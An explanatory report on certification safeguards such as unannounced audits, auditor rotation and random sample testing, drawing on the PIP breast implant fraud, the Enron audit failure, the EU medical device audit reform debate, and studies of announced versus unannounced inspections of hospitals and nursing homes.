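# Unannounced audits, auditor rotation and random sample testing as certification safeguards

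## Certification failures and the safeguards that followed

Certification means that an outside organisation checks whether a product, or a company's accounts, meets a legal or technical standard. Governments rely on it because they lack the staff to examine everything. In many fields the certifier is a private firm hired and paid by the company it examines. When such a firm approves something that later proves dangerous or false, legislators tend to turn to the same few remedies: audits without notice, a compulsory change of auditor after some years, laboratory tests on randomly drawn units, and a second expert opinion on the riskiest products. Most of the experience with these remedies comes from older fields such as medical devices and company accounts. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because the EU AI Act gives private certifiers a part in approving some AI systems, and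 several proposals would have outside auditors examine the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

### Who hires the certifier, and what the certificate covers

EU law calls such a certifier a notified body. A member state designates and supervises the organisation and notifies the European Commission of it. But the manufacturer can choose any notified body in the EU, and signs a private contract with it. The notified body then carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product, or the system that produces it, meets the legal requirements.

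*État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires*, the French health ministry and AFSSAPS's account of the breast implant case discussed below, describes how certification worked for medical devices. AFSSAPS was then France's regulator of medicines and medical devices. For a device in the highest risk class, the notified body examined the design dossier and audited the manufacturer's quality management system (its documented processes for design, production, checking and correction). If both were satisfactory, it issued two certificates. The manufacturer itself then declared that the product conformed, put the CE mark on it and could sell it across the EU. Afterwards the notified body returned, usually once a year, for a surveillance audit and sent its report to the manufacturer. The national authority was told which certificates the body had granted, suspended or refused,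 but saw the audit reports only if it asked for them.

A certificate of this kind therefore confirms only that, on a certain date, the file described an acceptable design and the company had procedures that ought to produce it. It does not establish that a unit leaving the factory two years later matches the file. The manufacturer had to tell the notified body before changing a raw material, and the system relied heavily on it to do so.

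The public authority provided a second check after the notified body. It could inspect factories and test products, and usually did so after some sign of trouble. From 2000 to 2011, AFSSAPS had between five and nine medical device inspectors to oversee several thousand manufacturers and distributors.

### The PIP case

Jean-Claude Mas founded the breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in 1991 at La Seyne-sur-Mer in southern France. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification group, approved PIP's quality system in October 1997. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into the highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also approved the design of PIP's silicone implant. The approved design used a medical silicone gel from the supplier NuSil.

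By then PIP was filling most of its silicone implants with a gel of its own. At least nine tenths of the gel was plain silicone oil from distributors of industrial chemicals. The rest was a reactive oil and a little resin made to protect electronic components. AFSSAPS found no test showing that the mixture was safe and no written procedure for making it, and the composition varied from batch to batch. Many accounts date the switch to 2001, but the criminal investigation put it at October 2002, according to the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*, 2023). Mas told inspectors in 2010 that he had always used the gel.

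AFSSAPS lists eleven surveillance and renewal audits by TÜV Rheinland between October 1998 and January 2010. Each time, the auditors found that the quality system complied. Six of the audits took place after October 2002, and the last finished seven weeks before the fraud came to light.

Surgeons' reports and a tip-off exposed PIP. French surgeons reported 8 incidents with its silicone implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. One surgeon wrote to the French regulator, AFSSAPS, in November 2008, got no answer, and wrote again eleven months later by registered post, listing 13 destroyed implants. In November 2009 AFSSAPS received an informant's photographs through one of its own experts. They showed drums of raw material that did not come from NuSil, one of them labelled with PIP's name. AFSSAPS summoned the company in December and asked for its suppliers and sales figures. PIP mentioned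 only NuSil, and some of its figures were inconsistent. In March 2010 the agency sent an inspector and a technical expert, who found the substitution on their second day. AFSSAPS suspended the implants on 29 March, and TÜV Rheinland withdrew all of PIP's certificates a week later.

This was a for-cause audit, one prompted by a specific sign of trouble, but the agency gave PIP five days' notice. It later explained that it had done so because its inspectorate did not suspect fraud at that point, which is odd given the photographs.

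AFSSAPS saw no obvious reason to think that even an unannounced inspection would have caught PIP's elaborate fraud earlier, according to the English summary of its findings, *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2020). The same document still recommends more unannounced inspections that include taking samples for testing and comparing the raw materials bought with the finished products made.

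Evidence from the later lawsuits suggests that the fraud was less well hidden than the agency supposed. PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants meant to contain it. The auditors had checked the purchasing department during their visits, and those who spoke to the criminal investigators said the supply of raw materials was one of the first things they looked at in a surveillance audit. The Cour de cassation called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. TÜV Rheinland had argued that the mismatch was harder to find than it sounds, because an auditor would have had to pick one gel out of many materials, allow for old stock and cancelled orders, and work out how much each product line needed, which made sense only if something already looked wrong. This argument has some merit for a year of low purchases, but it is harder to accept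 for a year with none.

The auditors also seem to have seen more than their conclusions conveyed. *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a second Cour de cassation judgment of the same day, concerned TÜV Rheinland France, the sister company whose staff carried out or joined the audits. These auditors had recorded large and recurring departures from the approved system in sterilisation, complaint handling and incident reporting, but they played down the importance of these findings and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The court also noted that the firm had grown progressively closer to its client.

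### What the law asked of a notified body

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. She lost in the first two German courts. The appeal court held that regular announced visits were enough as long as nothing pointed to improper production. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the old Medical Devices Directive, 93/42, had required.

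In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, usually cited as *Schmitt*, the facts before the Court of Justice of the European Union were that TÜV Rheinland had made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced, and had never inspected the business records or had a device examined. TÜV Rheinland's case relied on the word "may" in the directive, which provided that a notified body "may pay unannounced visits" and order tests during them.

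The court agreed that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But unlimited discretion would have made the body's duty to suspend or withdraw unsound certificates meaningless, so once there was evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that notified bodies are there to protect the end users of devices, but left it to national law to determine when patients can claim damages from them.

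So the duty to look more closely began only when there was evidence of a problem, and an announced review of paperwork is a poor way to find it. Evidence held elsewhere did not reliably reach the people who needed it, and TÜV Rheinland and AFSSAPS could each take the other's silence as reassurance. TÜV Rheinland maintained in the French proceedings that the rules did not entitle it to surgeons' incident reports, while AFSSAPS complained that TÜV Rheinland had not forwarded its annual reports.

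French judges have since strengthened the *Schmitt* duty. The Cour de cassation holds that a notified body must check the devices or the purchase records, or visit unannounced, when there are signs of non-compliance, and that a mismatch in the purchase records is itself such a sign. However, its two judgments of May 2023 overturned parts of the rulings under appeal because the lower courts had contradicted themselves about dates. One had blamed the certifier for the whole period from April 2001 while dating the fraud to late 2002. The other had ruled that the duty to make surprise visits began in September 2006, although the purchase records had looked wrong since 2004 at the latest. TÜV Rheinland has insisted that a notified body could not have detected the fraud through the tasks the rules assign to it, according to the French medical newspaper *Le Quotidien du Médecin*.

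Without waiting for the courts, the European Commission acknowledged in its *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) that notified bodies interpreted the rules differently and had no established practice for unannounced audits. It asked them to start carrying out such audits. Where swapping raw materials could cause harm, it also asked them to check that the quantity of approved material matched the quantity of finished products. The recommendation was not binding, but the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR) later made unannounced audits compulsory.

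### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The modern debate about changing auditors goes back to Enron, a Houston energy-trading company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had audited Enron since the mid-1980s and had approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a partner who refused to sign risked losing the firm both fees. Andersen's staff shredded Enron papers as investigators approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and little of it was left by the time the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. In response to the scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the partner who leads an audit to step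 aside after five years but lets the firm stay (partner rotation). The EU later required many companies to change the audit firm itself (firm rotation).

### Four weaknesses and three tests

PIP knew in advance the date of every audit that the European court counted, and Mas later told investigators that the company had hidden the ingredients of its gel. Unannounced audits are meant to leave a firm no time to hide materials. They are less effective against records that are false all year, and they don't help when the records are accurate but nobody adds up the figures.

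Long tenure is a different problem. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP for more than twelve years, and Andersen audited Enron for about sixteen. Over that time, the auditor comes to depend on the fee, and probably also on the goodwill of people it knows well. Rotation limits the length of the relationship. It also means a successor will read the file, which may make the current auditor more careful about what it records.

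A review of documents can miss what is in the product itself. Sample testing compares units from production or the market with what the certifier approved, and its reliability depends heavily on who picks the units. AFSSAPS notes that, in contrast to the practice of notified bodies, its inspectors choose their own samples and can seal them. In June 2001, however, the agency asked PIP to send it five implants, and the laboratory found only NuSil gel in them. That result accurately reflected PIP's production if the courts have the date of the fraud right, since the company did not switch gels until more than a year later. If Mas was telling the truth, PIP had sent implants that did not contain the substitute gel.

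Finally, a certifier's mistake can go unnoticed if nobody else checks its work. No second body reviewed TÜV Rheinland's approval of the implant's design. For certain high-risk devices, the MDR now requires the notified body's assessment to go to a panel of outside experts for scrutiny. Audits and inspections can be checked in a similar way through back-checks, in which someone independently repeats part of an auditor's work.

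Matching a remedy to a weakness does not show that the remedy works. For that, three questions apply to every safeguard:

- **Detection.** Does it find more violations than the ordinary check would have found?
- **Deterrence between checks.** Does the company behave better on the days when nobody is there?
- **Truthful reporting.** Does the auditor write down, and act on, what the audit found?

The same check can succeed in one respect and fail in another, as PIP's history shows. The March 2010 inspection succeeded at detection despite five days' notice, because the inspector had seen a photograph of the drums and knew what to look for. It can have deterred very little, since the agency had not visited the factory since June 2001. On the courts' dating of events, the 2001 sample test was accurate and honestly reported, but it had no visible effect on what PIP did next. By the time the agency's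 laboratory summed up its results in April 2003, the company had been using its own gel for six months.

TÜV Rheinland's audits also failed in how the auditors assessed the problems they found with sterilisation and complaints. The same auditors might well have seen more if they had arrived unannounced, perhaps even the drums, but they would still have been reporting on a client they had known for years and whose contract they hoped to keep.

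## Unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers

The MDR requires a notified body to audit each manufacturer without notice at least once in every five-year certificate cycle. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to abolish that minimum and reserve unannounced audits for cases where there is some sign of a problem.

### From a recommendation to a legal duty

In its 2013 recommendation, the European Commission asked notified bodies to visit every manufacturer without notice at least once every three years, at unpredictable times. It asked for more frequent visits if the devices carried a high risk, if devices of that type frequently failed to comply, or if the notified body had specific reasons to suspect the manufacturer. Each visit was to last at least a day and involve at least two auditors.

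The company named on a certificate may do little of the manufacturing itself. Auditors could therefore visit a subcontractor that ran an essential process, or a supplier of crucial components, as well as the manufacturer or instead of it. The Commission advised notified bodies not to sign a contract without access to every such site, however many intermediaries there were between the site and the manufacturer.

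A private certifier has no power to force its way into a factory, so its right of entry has to come from its contract. The Commission suggested that the contract require the manufacturer to supply an invitation letter where auditors need a visa, with the dates of signature and visit left blank for the notified body to fill in when it is ready to travel. Key suppliers should provide the same. The manufacturer should also say when it is not making the certified devices, so that auditors do not visit at those times. It should pay for the visit, including the devices the auditors take, the tests and any security arrangements.

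The contract was to let the notified body end it if the manufacturer or one of its key suppliers stopped allowing unannounced visits. This is a heavy sanction for the manufacturer, which cannot sell a higher-risk device without a certificate, but it is also awkward for the notified body, which loses a paying client.

The MDR, which has applied since May 2021, turned the recommendation into a requirement. Section 3.4 of Annex IX requires the notified body to carry out unannounced audits at random, at least once every five years, at the manufacturer's site and, where appropriate, at those of suppliers and subcontractors. The notified body must draw up a plan for these audits and may not disclose it to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that refuses entry breaches its duty to allow all necessary audits, and the notified body can then suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate.

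The audits became binding, but the minimum frequency fell from one every three years to one every five. The notified body may also combine the unannounced audit with the regular surveillance audit, in which case the manufacturer gets no extra day of inspection.

If a notified body makes only the minimum of one surprise visit per cycle, a manufacturer visited in the first year can be fairly sure of four years without another. The notified body could avoid this by drawing some clients for extra visits each year from its whole list, including those it has just visited. But some clients would then get two or three visits in a cycle and have to pay for them.

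### One visit, from arrival to report

The MDR requires the notified body to decide before the audit how it will choose and test samples. The 2013 recommendation describes what should happen on the day of the audit.

The auditors first pick a device that the factory has just made, ideally one still on the production line. They compare it with the technical documentation, the file that describes the approved product. Then they trace its critical components and materials backwards. For a silicone implant, they would start with its batch record, then identify the particular drum of gel used, and then find the supplier's delivery note for that drum. The auditors record any break in this chain as a finding, even if the implant itself looks perfect.

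In the Commission's version, the auditors tested the device only if the files did not show whether it conformed. The MDR makes testing a regular part of the visit, although the notified body may take devices from the market instead. Under the 2013 text, the auditors follow the test procedure in the manufacturer's technical documentation, which the notified body must have validated, and the manufacturer may run the test while they watch. This is practical because the factory has the equipment. However, a procedure that tests whether an implant's shell tears will not detect the wrong gel inside.

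Auditors who oversee the quality management system also check whether the work under way in the factory follows the written instructions, and whether both the work and the instructions comply with the law. They examine at least two critical processes in more detail, such as purchasing, sterilisation or the release of finished batches. One should be a process where problems are likely, and another should be especially important for safety.

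This comparison of running production with the records is hard to reproduce on an announced visit, because the manufacturer can decide which product to make, who is on shift and what is in the storeroom. The check on total quantities, which the Commission recommended after PIP as part of the ordinary quality system audit, works just as well on an announced visit.

After the audit, the notified body sends the manufacturer a report that includes any test results. The manufacturer has to correct any problems by a deadline. If it doesn't, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

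### What the audits have found

The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), the staff paper that estimates the savings from the reform, has a short passage and a cost table on unannounced audits. Neither gives the figures that would be most useful for judging how much the audits find: the number carried out each year, the share that turned up a serious non-conformity, and the number of certificates that notified bodies suspended or withdrew as a result. *Cost-savings* does state that the audits add little for manufacturers that consistently comply, and that a uniform minimum may lead to unnecessary checks.

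Most manufacturers may consistently comply, but a notified body's belief that a company does so rests largely on announced audits and on documents the company wrote. PIP passed eleven such audits.

Even a published rate of serious findings would be hard to interpret. A low rate could mean that unannounced audits were a waste of money, or that manufacturers behaved well because an audit might come at any time. A high rate among audits prompted by complaints would be weak evidence about random ones. The most informative approach would be to randomly assign similar manufacturers to announced or unannounced audits and compare the findings.

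Notified bodies hold the audit reports and could publish totals without naming their clients. Without such totals, no one can show whether the routine visits are superfluous, as the Commission claims, or whether dropping them would let dangerous devices through, as their defenders claim. The burden of proof should probably fall more on the Commission, since it is proposing the change.

### Would one visit in five years have caught PIP?

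According to the courts, PIP used its own gel from October 2002 until March 2010. If the MDR's minimum of one unannounced audit every five years had applied, with cycles running from the company's first certificate in October 1997, TÜV Rheinland would have had to make at least one surprise visit during the fraud, between October 2002 and October 2007. If the date had been chosen at random, the visit would on average have come in spring 2005. The chance of a second visit before the French inspectors arrived would have been about even. Under the three-year interval of 2013, PIP would have had at least two visits by October 2008.

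It is less certain what the auditors would have found. The drums of industrial silicone were probably near the production line on an ordinary working day, because most of the implants made there contained it, but the auditors would have had to recognise them. AFSSAPS's inspector and technical expert did not do so until their second day, even with photographs of the drums to guide them, and the 2013 minimum for an unannounced audit was one day. A sample test would have helped only if it covered the composition of the gel.

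Tracing materials looks more promising. To account for a newly made implant, PIP would have had to produce a delivery note from NuSil, the approved supplier. A few old notes might have satisfied an auditor who traced a single implant, but they could not have covered the whole output of 2004, when PIP bought no NuSil gel. Competent auditors making an unannounced visit under the present rules would therefore probably have exposed the fraud by about 2005, provided they added up the gel purchases. Doing so at an announced audit would have exposed it too, so AFSSAPS's doubts about the value of surprise in this case are reasonable to that extent.

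### What the audits cost

The costs are only slightly better documented than the findings. The European Commission used 33 responses to estimate a typical fee of €7,165 and typical travel costs of €5,050, for a total of €12,215. It counted that total once per auditor per day on site, then multiplied by the number of companies with a quality system certificate. The figures below are its median estimates and include in vitro diagnostics (products such as blood tests), which fall under a related regulation.

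| Company size | Certificate holders | Auditors and days | Cost of one audit | Total per five-year cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro and small | 8,452 | 1 auditor, 1 day | €12,215 | €103 million |
| Medium | 5,469 | 2 auditors, 1.5 days | €36,644 | €200 million |
| Large | 6,634 | 2 auditors, 2 days | €48,858 | €324 million |
| All | 20,555 | | | €628 million |

This comes to about €126 million a year. The Commission assumed that half the audits would disappear, which would save manufacturers about €63 million a year. It also modelled cuts of 30 and 70 per cent, which would save €38 million and €88 million.

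The main text of the same paper gives the total cost as €200 million per five-year cycle, which does not match the table. It also works out to €40 million a year, which is less than the paper's estimate of the savings from halving the audits. Most likely, somebody copied the €200.4 million figure for medium-sized companies instead of the total.

The €628 million figure is a rough estimate. The method counts travel for each auditor on each day, so two auditors on a two-day visit incur four sets of travel costs, which seems too many. But it assumes only one auditor for small companies, where the 2013 recommendation asked for two. The number of companies is also uncertain. When the Commission costs the annual surveillance audits, it uses only 3,694 certificates for medium-sized companies and 3,229 for large ones, which would reduce the total for unannounced audits to just under €400 million.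 The Commission's own range, based on its low and high cost assumptions, is €447 million to €897 million. These estimates exclude the time that a manufacturer's staff spend on the visit.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which contains the reform, values the European medical technology market at about €170 billion a year. Whichever figure is right, unannounced audits cost less than 0.1% of that. They are also a minor part of the planned savings, since the Commission expects to save €1.1 billion a year by ending the routine sampling of technical documentation.

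### The proposal to audit only for cause

The Commission adopted the proposal, COM(2025) 1023, on 16 December 2025. It would replace the five-year minimum with audits for cause. Notified bodies would audit a manufacturer unannounced, or at short notice, after device incidents, earlier non-compliance or market surveillance warnings, and would no longer have to make routine surprise visits to every manufacturer.

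The reform would also let a manufacturer with a good record have its regular surveillance audit every two years instead of every year. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and a periodic review would replace the present renewal procedure. A manufacturer with a good record might therefore see its auditors only every second year, always with advance notice.

The Commission has other reasons besides the auditors' fees. About 90 per cent of European device manufacturers are small or medium-sized, and the Commission argues that heavy requirements lead some of them to withdraw devices that patients need. There were 51 notified bodies under the MDR at the time of the proposal, and their limited number had created bottlenecks in certification. Auditing compliant companies leaves auditors less time for riskier ones.

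This last point is good in principle, but the gain would be small. The Commission's table implies about 10,000 auditor-days on site each year, so halving the visits would free about 5,000. That is a year's work for roughly two dozen people across the whole EU, or perhaps twice as many if travel and report writing are included.

Unannounced audits that require a cause also depend on warnings reaching the notified body in time. Surgeons' incident reports might have justified a surprise visit to PIP in 2008, if TÜV Rheinland had seen them. By then the fraud had run for five or six years, and a random visit would probably have taken place about three years earlier. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, cites PIP as a leading example of the safety problems that led to the MDR.

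The proposal would bring the law closer to the *Schmitt* rule, which required notified bodies to investigate further only once there was evidence of a problem. The proposal's triggers would be better defined, however, and notified bodies now know what can happen if they ignore them.

The notified body's incentives also matter, though the Commission's passage on these audits does not address them. When the law requires a surprise visit, the notified body doesn't have to justify it to the client. Under the new rule, the client would take a surprise visit as a sign that the notified body suspects something. A notified body that wants to keep the contract may hesitate to make such a visit, and the evidence would often be ambiguous enough to let it wait for the next scheduled audit.

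The proposal is still some way from becoming law. The Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records that national delegations broadly supported the aims but had more work to do before agreeing a position. Several were wary of the combined effect of so many simplifications. Oliver Schenk, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, leads the work in the European Parliament and had published a draft report by July, according to the International Diabetes Federation's statement *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026). The public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, an article in the German pharmacists' journal Pharmazeutische Zeitung. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027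 and will then have to agree a common text with the Council.

### The objections, and who earns from the audits

BEUC, the umbrella body for European consumer organisations, has made the most direct objection. It argues in *Consumer Recommendations Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) that an unannounced audit should not need a cause. In its shorter list of demands, *key points on medical devices* (2026), it asks that authorities remain able to audit any manufacturer at random.

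If "authorities" means public regulators, their unannounced audits are a somewhat different safeguard, because a regulator does not depend on the manufacturer for business. The MDR already requires national authorities to inspect manufacturers, without notice if necessary. But the effectiveness of this power depends on having the staff to use it, as AFSSAPS's long absence from PIP's factory showed.

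Doctors' organisations are more ambivalent, because both device shortages and unsafe devices cause problems for doctors. The BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents 34 European medical societies, considers reform necessary because the MDR has raised costs and made some essential devices harder to get. But it insists that simplification must not weaken the safeguards for patients.

Notified bodies object too, and they have money at stake. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, including TÜV Rheinland, warned on the day of the committee vote that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Fees make up about three fifths of the Commission's cost estimate, so unannounced audits bring notified bodies roughly €74 million a year, and halving the number of audits would cost them about €37 million. The reform would also reduce the fees that small manufacturers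 pay, and the Council of the European Union notes that some governments fear this could put some notified bodies at risk.

Manufacturers have the opposite interest, since they pay for the visits and lose working time to them. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a good reason to give extra weight to groups that neither pay for the audits nor earn from them, and to ask both industries for data.

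### Team-NB's three levels of surveillance

Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, responded to the proposal in April with *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026), to which about 50 experts contributed. They suggested rewarding manufacturers for good compliance, with most attention early in a product's life, when they think most problems arise. They also asked for notified bodies to have access to EUDAMED, the EU's device database, which could help with the kind of communication failure seen in the PIP case.

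Team-NB's *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026), adopted on 30 June, turns this idea into draft legal text. The notified body would assign each manufacturer, or a group of its devices, to one of three levels. The level would determine how often the notified body carries out surveillance audits and unannounced audits, and how much documentation and how many products it samples.

Every manufacturer would start on the highest level after its first certification. It could move to the medium level after three years without a warning sign, and to the reduced level after six, but a single event could move it straight back up. At any level, the notified body could still audit for cause and the national authority could demand additional measures.

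The warning signs include serious incidents with a confirmed link to the device, safety recalls and similar corrective actions, major or repeated non-conformities in the last two assessments, and failure to fix problems on time. They also include late safety reports, slow and inadequate answers to the notified body's questions, and credible information from doctors, patients, authorities or people who learned of a problem through their work. A letter like the one the French surgeon sent in 2008 or an informant's photographs would therefore qualify if they reached the notified body.

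This seems a better design than the Commission's. It keeps close surveillance for new manufacturers, about whom the notified body knows least, and makes a company earn lighter treatment over several years. Because the law would set the levels, an auditor could also point to the rules when a client complained about a visit.

It works less well for a manufacturer that hides its violations, because a clean record may mean only that nobody has found anything. If only the conclusions of TÜV Rheinland's auditors had counted, PIP could have reached the reduced level in October 2003, six years after its first certificate and one year after it began using its own gel. The recurring problems with sterilisation and complaint handling should have kept it on the highest level, but the same auditors would have had to treat those problems as serious.

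Randomly visiting some manufacturers on the lowest level would reduce this risk. According to the Commission's figures, the present minimum costs a small manufacturer about €2,400 a year and a large one just under €10,000, and less frequent random visits would cost less.

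## Evidence from inspections with and without notice

Random visits to manufacturers with clean records are worth their cost only if they find problems that announced audits miss, or if the chance of a visit keeps manufacturers following the rules between visits. Nobody has published data that would settle this for European device makers. But researchers have studied inspections of hospitals, nursing homes, drug factories and polluting plants, and a simple model of a firm's choice helps to explain why the results of these studies differ.

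### When cheating pays

Suppose a manufacturer saves *s* each month by using an unapproved material, and loses *F*, including fines, lost sales and recall costs, if an inspector discovers it. If the chance of discovery in any month is *h*, a month of cheating costs the firm *hF* on average, so cheating is profitable only when *s* is greater than *hF*.

If the firm saves €20,000 a month by cheating and would lose €1 million if caught, cheating stops being profitable once the monthly chance of discovery exceeds 2 per cent. The table applies this threshold to different inspection schedules, assuming that every visit uncovers the cheating.

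| Schedule | Monthly chance of discovery (*h*) | Average cost of a month's cheating (*hF*) | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, once a year on average | 8.3% | €83,000 | No |
| Random, once in three years on average | 2.8% | €28,000 | No |
| Random, once in five years on average | 1.7% | €17,000 | Yes |
| Once a year on a known date | Zero in 11 months out of 12 | Zero in 11 months out of 12 | Yes, for 11 months |

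With these invented figures, random visits would deter the firm at the interval the European Commission recommended in 2013, but not at the MDR's five-year minimum. Other figures would change which intervals deter it, but the result in the last row would stay the same. A firm that knows the date can cheat for eleven months, save €220,000 and tidy up before the auditors come. Even a loss of €100 million if caught would not deter it, because the chance of discovery in those months is zero.

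An unannounced visit can be almost as easy to plan around as an announced one. If inspectors never return within nine months of their last visit, the firm can cheat for those nine months and save €180,000 without knowing when the next visit will be.

The visit also has to find the cheating. If auditors miss it half the time, *h* falls by half, and a random visit every three years no longer deters this firm. Heavier penalties can't always make up for rare visits, because a company cannot lose more than it has. PIP, for example, was insolvent by the time Elisabeth Schmitt went to court.

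Random visits sometimes deter less cheating than visits confined to a known period. With one random visit in five years, the firm in the example cheats all the time. If the auditors always came at some point in the fifth year, the firm would stop cheating from the start of that year until the visit. Unpredictable timing helps when the average risk of a visit is high enough to deter cheating, and that level has to be estimated from data.

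Under a for-cause rule, *h* becomes the chance that cheating produces a warning sign, that the sign reaches the notified body, and that the notified body then visits and finds the problem. The advantage is that honest firms rarely have to pay for a visit. But for *h* to reach 2 per cent a month, all of these steps would have to happen within about four years on average. In the PIP case, the surgeons' reports might have justified a visit after five or six years.

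### Hospitals

The most direct test of advance notice is a trial in Denmark. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, invited all 30 of the country's public hospitals, and 23 took part. They randomly assigned 12 to an unannounced survey (the usual word for an inspection in health care) and 11 to an announced one.

The trial used a mild deception to keep some surveys unannounced. Every hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the surveyors, and assumed that the survey would take place on the two days before. This was true for the announced group, but the surveyors visited the other group about three months early. Teams of one doctor and one nurse spent two days checking departments against 113 indicators, such as those for identifying patients and giving them their medicines.

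The surveyors found a fault in 4.0 per cent of their checks at hospitals surveyed without notice and 3.5 per cent at those given notice. The difference estimated in the statistical analysis, 0.6 percentage points, could easily be due to chance (P = 0.54).

The researchers had expected surprise surveys to double the rate of faults found, from 5 to 10 per cent. The trial rules out an effect that large, but not a smaller one. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.3 percentage points fewer faults without notice to 2.5 points more. At the upper end, surprise surveys would find about 70 per cent more faults than the base rate of 3.5 per cent. The trial was also less sensitive than planned, because results within the same hospital were much more alike than the researchers had assumed.

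A bigger difficulty is that the hospitals had little reason to prepare. The organisers had agreed that the results would stay confidential and would not affect any hospital's accreditation, so *F* in the model was close to zero. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who knew the date may simply have done nothing, although they could not confirm a rumour that this had happened. Even the ordinary Danish surveys carried no formal financial penalty, though the accreditation body published the outcomes. And the hospitals in the unannounced group were expecting surveyors three months later, so some may have begun to prepare.

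The trial therefore partly supports the European Commission's position on detection. Where organisations mostly comply and have nothing to hide, unannounced inspections reveal little more than announced ones. The trial is less relevant to a factory that would lose its certificate if auditors saw the storeroom. A factory can also move some drums before an audit much more easily than a hospital can change how hundreds of nurses identify patients.

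Other evidence on hospital surveys is mixed. An earlier pilot in two Australian programmes, cited by Ehlers and colleagues, indicated that more organisations would miss the accreditation threshold at short notice than had missed it in their previous survey. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because other things may have changed between the surveys. Australia ran a further trial in 2017 and then made short-notice assessment compulsory for all its hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*. That paper is the plan for a study of how the change has affected safety and quality culture. The Danish trial did not examine culture, and it could not show whether hospitals behave better all year round when a visit could come at any time.

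The Joint Commission inspects the American hospitals it accredits without warning every 18 to 36 months, and a hospital can lose its accreditation after a bad result. Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and colleagues compared Medicare patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, against 7.21 per cent of the others. Miller (2017), in *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway*, Harvard Medical School's account of the study, gives the relative reduction as 1.5 per cent. This is smaller than the raw percentages imply, presumably because the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. At major teaching hospitals the reduction was nearly 6 per cent.

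It is unclear what the staff did differently. Hospital infections, pressure ulcers and non-fatal cardiac arrests did not change, although inspectors pay close attention to them. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses are more careful when someone is watching. That is plausible, but the effect is small and its mechanism is unknown, so the finding calls for some caution.

If the effect is real, it suggests that the possibility of an inspection is a weak deterrent. The hospitals knew that inspectors could arrive in any week, but they did not maintain the standard they reached during visits, and the improvement faded soon afterwards. With a visit only every two years or so, the chance of one in a given week is about 1 per cent.

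The study also shows that even unannounced inspections can fail to capture normal practice, since staff can become more careful within minutes of the inspectors' arrival. Factories are easier to inspect in this respect because some violations leave physical traces. Although a worker can put on gloves when the auditors walk in, the company cannot replace the gel inside implants made the day before. For violations of this kind, at least, a for-cause rule would lose more of the benefit of surprise in a factory than these hospital results suggest.

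### Nursing homes between visits

Inspectors usually know how a firm behaves only on the days they are there, which makes deterrence hard to measure. American nursing homes are a rare exception because they report every care worker's daily hours from payroll records, and Medicare records show when patients die.

*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) follows nursing homes from one inspection to the next. State inspectors must visit each home without notice at least once every 15 months, and about once a year on average. In practice, 74 per cent of inspections take place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. A manager who has just had an inspection can therefore expect several months without another.

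The researchers combined several measures into an index of effort. It is based mostly on staffing hours per resident, but also on how many residents receive antipsychotic drugs, which homes sometimes use to keep people quiet. Effort jumped during the inspection and stayed somewhat high for about 20 weeks, when inspectors might return to check that the home had corrected its faults. It was low in the middle of the cycle and rose again from about week 35, as the next inspection became likely.

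Patients' survival followed the same pattern. An increase in effort of one standard deviation was associated with 5.4 per cent lower mortality. Outside the inspection week, effort varied over the cycle by only about 0.15 of a standard deviation, which corresponds to a change in mortality of less than 1 per cent, though this still amounts to many deaths across the whole country.

The researchers found no sign that sicker patients arrived in the middle of the cycle when they predicted each patient's survival from age, diagnoses and other facts recorded before admission. They also found that homes raised their effort sooner in states where inspectors return sooner, which is good evidence that the homes were responding to the risk of inspection. For-profit homes responded more strongly than non-profit ones.

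Gandhi and colleagues then built a model of the homes' choices to estimate what other inspection schedules would do:

| Change to the present system | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Abolish routine inspections | 886 more deaths a year |
| Make 25% more inspections | 25% more lives saved |
| Keep the number, make the timing unpredictable | 10% more lives saved |
| Keep the number, inspect at fixed intervals | 12.9% fewer lives saved |

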